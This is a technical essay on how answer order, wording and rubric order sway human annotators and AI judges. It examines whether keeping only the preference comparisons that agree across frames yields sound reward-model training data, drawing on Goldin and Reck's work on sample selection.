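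The rewording test is more informative. Yagubyan gave two judges two equivalent sets of instructions and ran each set 20 times on each of ten questions. The majority verdict changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 trials matches the majority of 50 trials about 97% of the time, so chance alone should change only about one verdict in 20. The wording probably had a real effect, although the sample is small and the ten questions may have been harder than average.

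The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the same judges usually picked a consistent winner when they compared the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences in quality. That may be so, but a judge can consistently prefer one answer while scoring the two almost equally. In a preference reversal, the judge would score one answer higher but choose the other. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people did this, choosing one option but rating the other higher.

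### Order effects in judges and reward models

An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, so the order of two responses cannot affect its scores, except through the labels it learned from. Some newer reward models read both responses together, as a judge does. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on benchmarks with known correct answers, first with the responses in one order and then with every pair reversed. They trained their own system, Rubric-ARM, on pairs in random order.

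| Model | PPE-IFEval, one order | PPE-IFEval, reversed | InfoBench, one order | InfoBench, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 62.3% | 74.2% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 86.1% | 87.9% |

On PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, RRM-7B's accuracy changed by 46 percentage points when the order of the responses changed. At least 46% of its verdicts must therefore have changed, and chance could not plausibly produce so large a shift in one direction.

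Accuracy can change little even when many verdicts reverse, however. If the correct response comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first response is 50% accurate in both orders, even though swapping the order reverses every verdict. Rubric-ARM's stable accuracy is encouraging, but showing that its verdicts rarely reverse would require comparing them pair by pair. The researchers also didn't run the same order twice, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

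Order can matter even when a judge sees only one response. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to score responses with a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. They listed the five scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both.

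When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Overall, rubric order alone changed which response scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. The judges ran at temperature zero by default, which leaves little room for chance. But some of the changes may only have broken ties, because a judge that gives whole-number scores to four responses will often give two of them the same score.

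The closest measurement for positive and negative questions is Christian and colleagues' comparison of "best" and "worst" scores. It does not give a reversal rate, because they did not ask a judge to pick the better of two responses and then the worse of the same two.

### How far these results apply to people

Results on AI judges apply directly when a developer uses those judges to label training data, but they are a poor guide to the size or direction of framing effects in people. Even AI judges given the same prompts differ, with some favouring the first position and others the last. People also show order effects. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one.

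When the opposite choice was falsely attributed to them, human annotators missed 91% of the swaps, whereas most of the AI judges almost never accepted that they had made it. The judges could reread their first answer, while the people saw only the swapped response.

Inconsistency may concentrate on harder judgments in both groups. Yagubyan's judges were least consistent on coding, writing and reasoning questions, and most consistent on factual knowledge and roleplay. In PluriHarms, annotators rarely changed their minds about the harmless Goldman Sachs question but often did about the security request, whose average rating was near the middle of the scale. Three pairs of requests are too few to establish a pattern, and none of these studies gives the rate at which changing the frame reverses human comparisons. A developer who needs that rate would have to measure it by asking the same annotators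 about a sample of pairs at least twice under each frame.

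## Keeping only comparisons that agree across frames

After a developer has asked about each pair under several frames, the agreement filter drops the pairs whose answers conflict. It is easier to add to an existing system than a set of rewards because it changes only the training data.

### The filter step by step

1. Choose the frames to test, such as the two orders of a pair or the "take" and "turn down" wordings.
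2. Collect a label for the pair under each frame.
3. Keep the pair if the same option wins under every frame, and drop it otherwise.
4. Fit the reward to the pairs that remain.

Between steps 2 and 3, the developer has to translate each answer into the option it favours. For example, a judge that answers "the first response" both before and after a swap has picked two different responses, and a user who turns down trip b has picked trip a.

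Using two frames doubles the number of labels the developer must collect, and the developer then discards those that conflict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three AI judges each compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order led to conflicting verdicts on 25%, 44% or 76% of the pairs, depending on the judge.

### What agreement does to errors

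Suppose that the better option wins under each frame with probability 0.7, independently of the other frames. Two frames both favour the better option with probability 0.49 and the worse one with probability 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time, and are right in 0.49/0.58, or 84%, of those cases. Demanding agreement from more frames raises accuracy further but keeps fewer pairs:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Kept pairs that are right | Right pairs from 1,000 labels | Wrong pairs from 1,000 labels |
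|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, no filter | 100% | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| Two frames agree | 58% | 84% | 245 | 45 |
| Three frames agree | 37% | 93% | 114 | 9 |
| Five frames agree | 17% | 99% | 34 | fewer than 1 |
| Majority of five frames | 100% | 84% | 167 | 33 |

On these assumptions, the two-frame filter is as accurate as a majority vote over five frames, and the same labelling budget yields 290 pairs instead of 200. Requiring all five frames to agree removes almost every error but leaves only 34 pairs.

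*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a filter with a looser threshold, which keeps more pairs. The filter asks an AI judge about each pair eight times and keeps the pair if at least five answers match. With two possible answers, this removes only four–four splits. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the filter would keep 86% of pairs, and the majority answer would be right for about 93% of those. However, the filter repeats the question without changing the frame, so it would keep every pair from a judge that always favours the first response.

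Independence is a strong assumption, because errors can also repeat from frame to frame or reverse with it. Each judge below is right 70% of the time in either order, with the better response equally likely to come first:

| Source of the judge's errors | Two orders agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same wrong response in both orders on 30% of pairs | 100% | 70% |
| Errs at random, independently in each order | 58% | 84% |
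| Knows the answer on 40% of pairs, picks the first response on the rest | 40% | 100% |

The judge whose choices agree most often across frames is the least accurate after filtering, so a high agreement rate is not evidence that the remaining labels are right.

Length bias belongs in the first row. AI judges tend to score longer answers higher, as Xu and colleagues note in their study of rubric order, and a swap doesn't change an answer's length. If the judge always picks the longer answer, every pair passes the filter and the reward model learns to favour length. If the judge's choices are partly random, filtering strengthens the bias. Suppose the worse answer is longer, so the judge picks the better one only 40% of the time in each frame. After a two-frame filter, 31% of the surviving labels are right, and after a five-frame filter only 12% are.

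A developer could edit answers to equal length before testing them, but editing changes the option as well as the frame. A developer could also compare the judge with people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers a response and the probability that people do. Its method combines many AI labels with a smaller number of human ones. Human labels can expose a bias that the judge shows in every frame, if the people don't share it.

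### Four alternatives to dropping the pair

A developer can call a disagreeing pair a tie, average its labels, randomize the frame, or estimate the frame's effect and subtract it. The noisy trip user makes it possible to compare the results. This user picks a over b 79% of the time under "take" and 27% under "turn down", and answers once in each wording. Using only the labels for a and b gives:

| Treatment | What it assumes | Fitted advantage of a over b |
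|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Agreement reflects the options, not chance or a shared bias | +1.0 |
| Call it a tie | Options that reverse are equally good | +0.4 |
| Average the labels | Each frame deserves equal weight | +0.4 |
| Randomize the frame | The same, with enough labels for the frames to balance | +0.4 |
| Subtract the frame's effect | The effect is regular and the neutral point is known | +0.5, if neutral means midway |

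The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers often count one as half a win for each option. When two frames give opposite labels, recording a tie is then the same as averaging the labels. This treats the options as equally good, whereas dropping the pair leaves open how they compare.

Labelling a reversed pair as a tie can contradict the rest of the data. Suppose a consistent user's choice between a and b changes with the framing, as does their choice between a and c, but they always pick b over c. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting rewards are +0.76 for b, 0 for a and −0.76 for c. The learner then predicts that b beats a 68% of the time, although every label for that pair was a tie.

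Treating a reversal as a tie makes more sense when the frame is the order of the options. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges' order reversals occur mostly on pairs that are close in quality. The small model Gemma-3-4B was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs, but its verdicts on distant pairs were enough to recover a ranking comparable to those of much more consistent judges. Some reversals occurred on pairs that people rank far apart, which the paper attributes to judges treating those pairs as close. Recording these reversals as ties would misrepresent people's preferences.

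Xu and colleagues average over both orders when they use their judge, Rubric-ARM, for reinforcement learning. The judge compares each new response with a reference response twice, once in each order, and the new response earns half a point for each win. It therefore scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in only one, and 0 if it wins in neither.

Averaging can hide real differences when the frame has a strong effect. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) gives the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first response. If each pair is judged in both orders and the results are averaged, every response wins half the time, so all of them look equally good.

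Showing each pair once, in a random frame, takes half as many comparisons as showing it in two frames. In the long run it leads to the same fitted reward as averaging, but it doesn't show which pairs would have reversed. Xu and colleagues tested whether exact balance matters by changing the order of the scores in a rubric. They averaged each response's scores over ten orderings and compared the averages with human ratings. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and data set. Balanced orderings beat a fixed order repeated ten times in 8 of the 12, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. For judges that benefited, three orderings achieved about two-thirds of the improvement.

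Developers also shuffle the order of responses while training a reward model that takes both as input. *UniSRM* (2026) does this for a model that compares speech recordings, so that the model doesn't learn that one position tends to win. Shuffling during training can't correct a label that was wrong because of the order in which the annotator or AI judge saw the pair, so the developer would have to randomize that order too.

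Liusie and colleagues also estimate how often a judge picks each position, then multiply the odds of a first-position win by a constant chosen so that each position wins half the time. This subtracts a fixed amount from the first response's advantage on the logarithmic scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses. They tried it with four models on four aspects of summary quality, and accuracy rose in all 16 cases, by 0.1 to 6.4 percentage points.

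Estimating the effect also helps when some frames are more common than others. *DIAL* (2026) estimates a separate position effect for each judge. In one test, the researchers kept all the verdicts from one response order but only 5% from the other. In a second, they added artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time. The method remained stable, while methods that ignored order got worse.

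A single correction works best when the frame pushes every pair in the same direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position effect for each of three judges from swapped pairs of summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5's answers depended on order for 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in 68, whichever came first in 38, and followed neither pattern in 36. Subtracting one number would account for most of Claude-Haiku-4.5's reversals but few of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

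The correction also needs a neutral point. For order, the natural choice is a judge that gives no advantage to either position. For "take" and "turn down", no choice is as obvious. The midpoint puts a ahead of b by 0.5, but treating "take" as neutral puts a ahead by 4, and treating "turn down" as neutral puts b ahead by 3.

### Why one label per frame is not enough

The filter was supposed to leave a and b unranked, but the table above shows a ahead by 1.0. The noisy user picks a in both wordings 21% of the time and b in both 15% of the time. The filter drops the other 63% of cases, and the user picks a in 58% of those that remain.

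This follows from how the odds combine. If x wins with probability p under one frame and q under another, then among the cases where the frames agree, the odds that x wins are:

[p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)]

In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is the difference in reward, and multiplying odds adds their logarithms. The fitted advantage after filtering is therefore the sum of the advantages under each frame, here 4 − 3 = 1. For b and c it is 2 + 2 = 4, twice b's advantage under either frame.

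A filter that uses one noisy label per frame thus ranks options by their average reward across the frames, which is the kind of aggregation that P* avoids. For order effects, this may be what the developer wants. If the first position always adds the same amount to a response's advantage, the position effects cancel across the two orders, leaving only the difference between the responses, doubled. A preference for longer responses favors the same response in both orders, so it doubles too.

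Repeated answers under each frame bring the filter closer to P*. Suppose the noisy user compares each pair 25 times in each wording, and the developer takes the majority answer for each wording. The comparison of a with b then passes the filter less than 1% of the time, and the comparison of b with c passes about 91% of the time. Fifty answers per pair is a lot to ask of a person, but a developer can collect that many from an AI judge.

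### Filters in use

Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, was an early remedy for position bias in AI judges. Xu and colleagues trace the practice to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues. Developers have since used agreement between the two verdicts to select test questions, evidence and training data.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) applies the filter to test questions. The researchers ranked models by how well they write and by how well they judge. The two rankings matched much less closely when they kept questions on which the reference judge contradicted itself after a swap. They suggest that the filter removes pairs that are too similar to separate and pairs on which the judge is guessing. But it also removes any clear preference that reverses with the frame, like the one between a and b.

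*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two programs a person preferred. An AI judge compares the programs on a list of criteria, such as whether the output is easy to read, and answers A, B, tie or insufficient evidence for each. The system then swaps the programs, asks again, and discards any criterion on which the answer changes. A final judge uses the remaining answers to choose A, B or tie. Because the system filters individual criteria, it can still use the rest of a comparison when one answer is unstable.

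Adding the filter raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 comparisons, or about 38 more correct predictions. The researchers had already added other components, and the filter might contribute more or less without them. They didn't train a reward model on the filtered answers.

The paper's counts of removed answers do not add up. The text gives 25,464 out of 75,177, or 34%, but the accompanying table shows 55,511 remaining, which implies 19,666 removals, or 26%. Multiplying the table's totals by the share of each answer shows where those removals fell:

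| Answer | Before the filter | After the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the program shown first | 33,400 | 22,400 | −33% |
| B, the program shown second | 23,700 | 23,300 | −2% |
| Tie | 18,100 | 9,800 | −46% |

One would expect this from a judge that favours the first position. The bias may cause an answer of A, but an answer of B goes against it, so the judge nearly always picks the same program again when the order is swapped. Nearly half the ties also disappeared, so a single tie from this judge is weak evidence that two programs are equally good.

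Some errors can remain after the swap. In the paper's worked example, one criterion is whether the user can change the program's settings while it runs. Neither program fully allows this, but the judge awarded the criterion to one of them.

### Evidence from training

Xu and colleagues use the filter to select training data. They sample two responses from a language model, ask Rubric-ARM to compare them in both orders, and keep the pair only if the verdicts match. They then train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting models do well on several benchmarks, but the researchers did not train one on the unfiltered pairs, so the filter's contribution is unknown. They also credit shuffled training data with reducing Rubric-ARM's position bias, but they compared Rubric-ARM with other judges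 rather than with a version trained without shuffling.

*UniSRM* uses a related filter that discards comparisons forming a cycle. This avoids a false three-way tie but also removes sensible choices like the hotel traveller's.

Studies that do compare training with and without a filter use other criteria:

- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) drops pairs whose label conflicts with the score of a separate reward model. This improved results on almost all benchmarks for the two models tested.
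- *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulates users and keeps the labels of the 80% who seem most attentive. The average reward rose by over 10% and the win rate by roughly 5%, despite the smaller data set.
- *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) varies how much data two filters remove, from 10% to 40%, and finds the best results at about 20% to 30%.
- *DA-DPO* (2026) compares dropping easy pairs with giving them less weight. Reweighting did better, which the researchers attribute to the useful examples that the filter threw away.

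These results suggest that removing a moderate share of unreliable labels can help. They are weaker evidence about framing, because the preference within a pair can reverse with the frame even when the annotator is attentive and the label matches a reward model's score. A frame filter may also remove far more than 30% of the data, as it would have with two of the three judges that compared 1,120 pairs in both orders.

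*Clean First, Align Later* also gives a reason to use several judges. When both responses are harmful, a single judge that has to pick one has about an even chance of matching the existing label, so the pair often stays in the data. Several judges tend to split their votes, which makes removal more likely. But judges that all favour the first position can agree unanimously, so agreement among judges doesn't establish agreement across frames. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports good results from keeping only examples on which several evaluators agree, but warns against concluding that less data is always better. Changing the evaluators or their rubric changed which examples passed but made little difference to the trained model.

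### The fitted reward fills in the dropped pairs

Even with a perfect filter, the resulting system ranks every pair. If the filter keeps only the comparison of b with c, the developer then fits a reward that gives every trip a number, including a, so the learner again ranks a against b and c.

That ranking depends on how the developer fits the model. If each trip has its own reward and the developer adds a small penalty for large values, b gets a positive reward, c gets a negative reward of the same size, and a gets zero. The learner then ranks b above a and a above c, although it has no labels for a.

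Reward models usually score an option from its description, so they extend what they learned about options b and c to option a. Suppose b has both a better hotel and a shorter journey than c. A model that learns to reward the better hotel may rank option a first because of its dream destination, while one that learns to reward the shorter journey may rank it last. Both models fit the filtered data equally well, and neither model's score for option a is marked as a guess. An assistant trained to obtain high scores acts on that guess just as it acts on the comparison of b with c. DPO has the same problem, since the trained model can still be more likely to produce one of two responses whose comparison the filter dropped.

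A list of the dropped pairs would help only if the assistant met the same pairs again. For new options, a developer could train a second model to predict whether the frames would agree, and have the assistant treat a pair as unranked when disagreement is likely. The developer could also keep a separate reward for each frame, which records the disagreement directly.

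## What is lost when inconsistent comparisons are dropped

The comparisons that pass the agreement filter are not a random sample of those a developer collects. Whether a comparison passes depends on how far apart the options are and how easily framing sways the person comparing them. Either factor may be related to which option people prefer, so the remaining labels can misrepresent the preferences of the people whose comparisons were dropped.

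Dropping inconsistent comparisons is a form of what statisticians call sample selection. Goldin and Reck (2018) use this idea in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. They first work out what the consistent choosers prefer, then ask how far the result extends to people whose choices reverse when the frame changes.

### What consistent choosers prefer

In the running example, an internet company wants to use customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, the company needs a customer's permission, and 40% give it. Under an opt-out policy, the company may use the data unless the customer objects, and 65% don't object. Each customer sees only one policy, so nobody can observe who would have chosen differently under the other.

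Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- Frame separability: the frame does not change which option a person prefers. A customer who wants privacy wants it under both policies.
- Frame exogeneity: the frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose under either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
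- Frame monotonicity: the frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction. No customer would share data under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

By monotonicity, a customer who shares under opt-in would also share under opt-out, so the 40% who share under opt-in are consistent. Similarly, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. Because the policy a customer sees is unrelated to how they would choose, both percentages apply to the whole customer base. Consistent choosers therefore make up 75% of customers, and 40/75, or 53%, of them prefer to share.

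In general, let Y(0) be the share of people who choose option 1 under the frame that discourages it, and Y(1) the share under the frame that encourages it. The share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 is then:

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

A developer can use this formula when each annotator sees only one frame, for example when half see a pair of responses in one order and half see it in the other. This halves the number of labels needed from each annotator and avoids the risk that an annotator's first answer influences the second. But the formula gives only a proportion and doesn't identify which labels are consistent, so the developer can't use it to decide which comparisons to keep.

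The formula is also sensitive to random error. If every annotator chooses by tossing a coin, each response wins half the time in both orders, and the formula implies that all the annotators are consistent and evenly divided. Monotonicity rules this out, because a quarter of coin-tossers would go against the frame both times. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. The formula counts half of them as consistently choosing option 1 and half as consistently choosing the other, which pulls the result towards 50%. If some customers may be frame-defiers, the data imply only that at least 53% of the consistent ones prefer to share.

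### From consistent choosers to everyone

The remaining 25% of customers go along with whichever policy they see, so we cannot tell from their choices what they prefer. Between 40% and 65% of all customers want to share, depending on how many of this group do. Sharing has majority support only if more than 40% of this group prefers it.

Without monotonicity, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Suppose 35% of customers are frame-defiers, 60% follow the policy, and 5% share under both policies. These groups produce the observed shares of 40% and 65%, but only the 5% reveal a preference, and the other 95% could prefer either option. Goldin and Reck point out that even if 55% of people choose an option under one frame and 60% under the other, most people could still prefer the alternative.

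They express the gap between consistent choosers and everyone as a covariance. Let Y* be 1 for a person who prefers option 1 and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 for a consistent chooser and 0 otherwise. Then:

share of everyone preferring option 1 = share of consistent choosers preferring it − cov(Y*, C) / share who are consistent

The covariance is positive when people who prefer option 1 are more consistent than people who do not. Suppose 20% of the inconsistent customers want to share. The population share is then 45%, and the covariance is 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.0625. The consistent choosers' 53.3% therefore overstates support for sharing by 0.0625 / 0.75, or 8.3 percentage points.

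The likely sign of the covariance depends on why some people are consistent, and Goldin and Reck consider two models. In one, consistency is a fixed trait or depends on characteristics, such as education, that are unrelated to the decision. The covariance is zero unless those characteristics also affect preferences. For example, educated customers might be both more consistent and more protective of their data.

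In the other model, people think about a choice only when the difference between the options is worth the effort, so the consistent choosers are the people with the most at stake. Suppose 60% of customers mildly prefer to share, and half of them choose actively. The other 40% strongly prefer privacy, and all of them choose actively. Then only 43% of consistent choosers want to share.

Even if the bias is the same size under both models, the harm to the people the filter leaves out may differ. If effort explains inconsistency, each of them has little to lose from a wrong guess, but if inconsistency is a trait, some of them may care a great deal about the outcome.

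All this assumes that inconsistent choosers have a preference to recover. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that someone who rejects this assumption can limit the analysis to the consistent choosers. Bernheim and Rangel's P* does not require it.

### What the agreement filter keeps

Both models are relevant to training data, where the same annotator may judge hundreds of pairs. Suppose an annotator compares a pair once under each of two opposite frames. One frame adds a fixed amount to the better option's lead in reward and the other subtracts the same amount. The amount is 1 for slightly swayed annotators and 3 for strongly swayed ones, and all of them choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. The filter then keeps these shares of their comparisons:

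| Lead of the better option | Slightly swayed annotators | Strongly swayed annotators | Share of kept labels from slightly swayed annotators, if half are of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 79% |
| 2 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| 3 | 87% | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 56% |

Dropping inconsistent comparisons keeps more of the comparisons where one option is clearly preferred, and more of those made by annotators whom framing barely affects. These effects compound, so annotators who are strongly swayed by framing have the least influence on comparisons between closely matched options. If their tastes also differ from those of the other annotators, the reward model will learn the other annotators' tastes on the questions where the answer depends on taste.

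*Pair Difficulty Matters* found that when AI judges change their choice because the options are shown in a different order, the two options are usually close. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the same. But a clear preference can also reverse when the frame strongly affects one of the options, as the wording does with trip a.

For human annotators, the effect of selecting attentive people is less clear. Survey researchers face the same issue when they exclude respondents who fail an attention check, a question that tells people to pick a particular answer. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) finds only modest correlations between four such checks in one survey. Inattentive people sometimes pass by luck and attentive people sometimes fail by accident, so those who pass may not represent attentive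 people in general. The resulting bias can be large and go in either direction.

The loss can also be negligible. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey about AI regulation, about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. Analyzing only their answers gave essentially the same results, with slightly stronger preferences. An agreement filter may still have a larger effect than an attention check, because it removes a comparison based on the answer to that comparison instead of removing a person based on one unrelated question.

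Removing a few unreliable annotators would not eliminate the need for a filter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* concludes that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent. This counts against treating consistency purely as a fixed trait, although the paper's measure of inconsistency also includes differences that an annotator might have good reasons for.

### Selection in a panel of AI judges

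In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a result when researchers keep only consistent comparisons. The judges came from four open-weight model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, and together the judges gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own responses, but each saw responses from another model in its family.

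Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, which is more than random error alone can produce. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p in either order, its two choices disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, where it reaches 50%, so the average over easy and hard questions can't exceed 50% either. A judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability q reverses its choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50% and approaches 100% as q approaches 1.

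| Judge | Pairs reversed | First-position rate if the judge ignores content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.8% | 88% |
| Yi | 53.4% | 63% |
| Llama | 47.3% | cannot be inferred |
| Qwen | 42.1% | cannot be inferred |

The rates for Llama and Qwen are compatible with random error, a mild position bias, or both.

The researchers tested whether judges favour responses from their own family. For their main estimate, they averaged the two orders, so a pair counted as a tie if the verdict reversed with the order. Judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than they gave other families. When the researchers kept only the pairs that did not reverse, the figure was 21.1 points.

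Part of the increase is arithmetic, because reversed pairs contribute nothing to the 6.7 points. Removing them would raise the figure to about 15 points even if every judge lost the same share of pairs in every match-up. The rest must come from which comparisons were kept. At these reversal rates, Qwen supplies about 32% of the remaining pairs and Gemma 12%, although each judged a quarter of the original ones. Qwen also contributes heavily to the main estimate, which falls from 6.7 to 3.7 points without it. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat the 21.1 points as neither a corrected estimate nor a bound.

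A developer who trained on the surviving verdicts would be using this altered panel. A judge's preference for its own family does not depend on order, so it passes the filter, as does a preference for longer answers. Not all of the increase is harmful, since removing reversed pairs also makes the remaining verdicts more informative about quality. But in trying to remove position bias, the developer would also have changed how much each judge counts.

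Consistency and preference may also be linked on only some questions. In an exploratory analysis of four judges in *mimeo* (2026), the two that preferred a stereotyped version of an expert's advice were also the two most consistent under a swap when asked about alignment with the expert. The pattern disappeared when the same judges assessed quality. Four judges are too few to establish a link, but the difference suggests developers should check for selection separately on each question.

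### Does removing difficult pairs hurt training?

Developers already remove close or disputed pairs for other reasons, and some have found that this improves results. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a preference data set and measured how well they predicted the labels in the other half. They then dropped the pairs whose labels the models predicted worst and trained on the rest with DPO. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, by 9% to 16%.

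To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, they then reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but nearly random labels would have given the same result. Results from models of different sizes are better evidence that the difficult pairs contain information. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%.

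A pair can also be hard to predict because the annotator has an unusual preference. A filter based on prediction error would tend to remove such preferences even when the annotator holds them consistently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a related concern that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and pass that bias on to the trained model.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair of responses difficult when the scores AI raters gave them are close. In the two data sets they examined, the scores in about half the pairs differed by less than one point. DPO did worse when they trained only on difficult pairs. They then used DPO on the easier pairs and trained the model to imitate examples from the difficult ones (supervised fine-tuning). This worked better than using DPO on all the pairs.

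They conclude that difficult pairs contain useful information. However, supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred response, so the benefit may come from imitating a good answer. When the two responses are nearly equal, the rejected one might have worked just as well. The result is a reason to keep the text of a close pair, but weak evidence that the comparison itself is worth keeping.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an improvement from relabelling discarded pairs and putting them back, and cautions that not all of them are incorrect or useless. Language models and reward models did the filtering, so it remains unclear why the pipeline removed those pairs.

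None of these experiments removed pairs because the preference reversed when the framing changed. They also measured success mainly by average performance, which can rise even if the model gets worse at close calls or serves some users less well. To isolate the effect of selection, a developer would need to compare an agreement filter with other filters that keep the same number of pairs, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does for agreement among judges. The developer would also need to test the resulting models on the kinds of pairs that the agreement filter removed.

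### Reweighting, instruments and bounds

A developer who knows which kinds of comparisons are more likely to be dropped can give extra weight to the ones of those kinds that remain. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) uses this approach for data in which people compare only the items they happen to encounter. If a type of comparison has a one-in-four chance of entering the data, each one that enters counts four times.

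Reweighting works only if the remaining comparisons resemble the dropped ones with the same traits. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studies a similar selection problem in tests of AI models' reasoning. Keeping only the problems that a model had answered correctly inflated the result. Kept and dropped problems with the same number of reasoning steps still differed, so reweighting by that number removed only 23% to 34% of the error.

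Reweighting would make things worse for a comparison that reliably reverses. If the comparison passes the filter less than 1% of the time, as the comparison of a with b does after repeated questioning, each answer that passes would count more than a hundred times, even though it passed by chance.

Goldin and Reck's second remedy is a decision quality instrument, something that changes how consistently people choose without changing what they prefer. Their suggestions include time pressure and asking people to memorize a ten-digit number while they decide. For the privacy example, suppose the company randomly gives some customers a simpler form:

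| | Original form | Simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| Share under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer to share | 53% | 47% |

The simpler form makes another 20% of customers consistent, and consistent sharers rise by 5 percentage points of all customers. Only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. This is direct evidence that the original sample of consistent choosers was unrepresentative. The bounds on the proportion of all customers who want to share also narrow, from 40–65% to 45–50%.

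A developer could run the same experiment by randomly giving some annotators more time. The consistency principle would have to hold for both groups, and it would fail if hurried annotators picked the longer response whichever order the responses appeared in. In their *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck also warn that when the instrument makes only a few more people consistent, the estimate is imprecise and can be badly biased in small samples.

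Response times also give information about preferences and are easier to collect. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) assumes that an indifferent person takes equally long to follow either of two opposite frames, while someone who prefers the option that the frame favours picks it faster. An analyst can find the time when the share of people who have already picked option 0 under the frame favouring it and the share who have picked option 1 under the opposite frame add up to 100%. Those two shares are then the shares of the population that prefer each option. This method would fail for annotators who click on the first response without reading, because they would be the fastest of all.

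When none of these remedies is credible, a developer can still report bounds. Goldin and Reck do so with data from a large American firm that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment among new employees was 49% before the change and 86% after it. About 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. How many of all employees preferred to enrol depends on the assumptions:

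| Assumptions | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Separability, exogeneity and the consistency principle | 35% to 100% |
| The same, plus monotonicity | 49% to 86% |
| Also, consistency and preferring to enrol do not have a negative covariance | 49% to 78% |
| Instead, people choose actively only when the stakes exceed the effort | 69% |
| Instead, consistency is unrelated to preference among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
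| Instead, consistency is unrelated to preference altogether | 78% |

An analyst who drops inconsistent choosers and treats the rest as typical makes the assumption in the last row. The data are evidence against this assumption, because groups with more consistent employees also had stronger preferences for enrolling. Better-paid employees were more likely both to be consistent and to prefer enrolling. With other characteristics held constant, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Dropping inconsistent choosers would therefore have under-represented the lowest-paid employees, who were also the least likely to want the plan.

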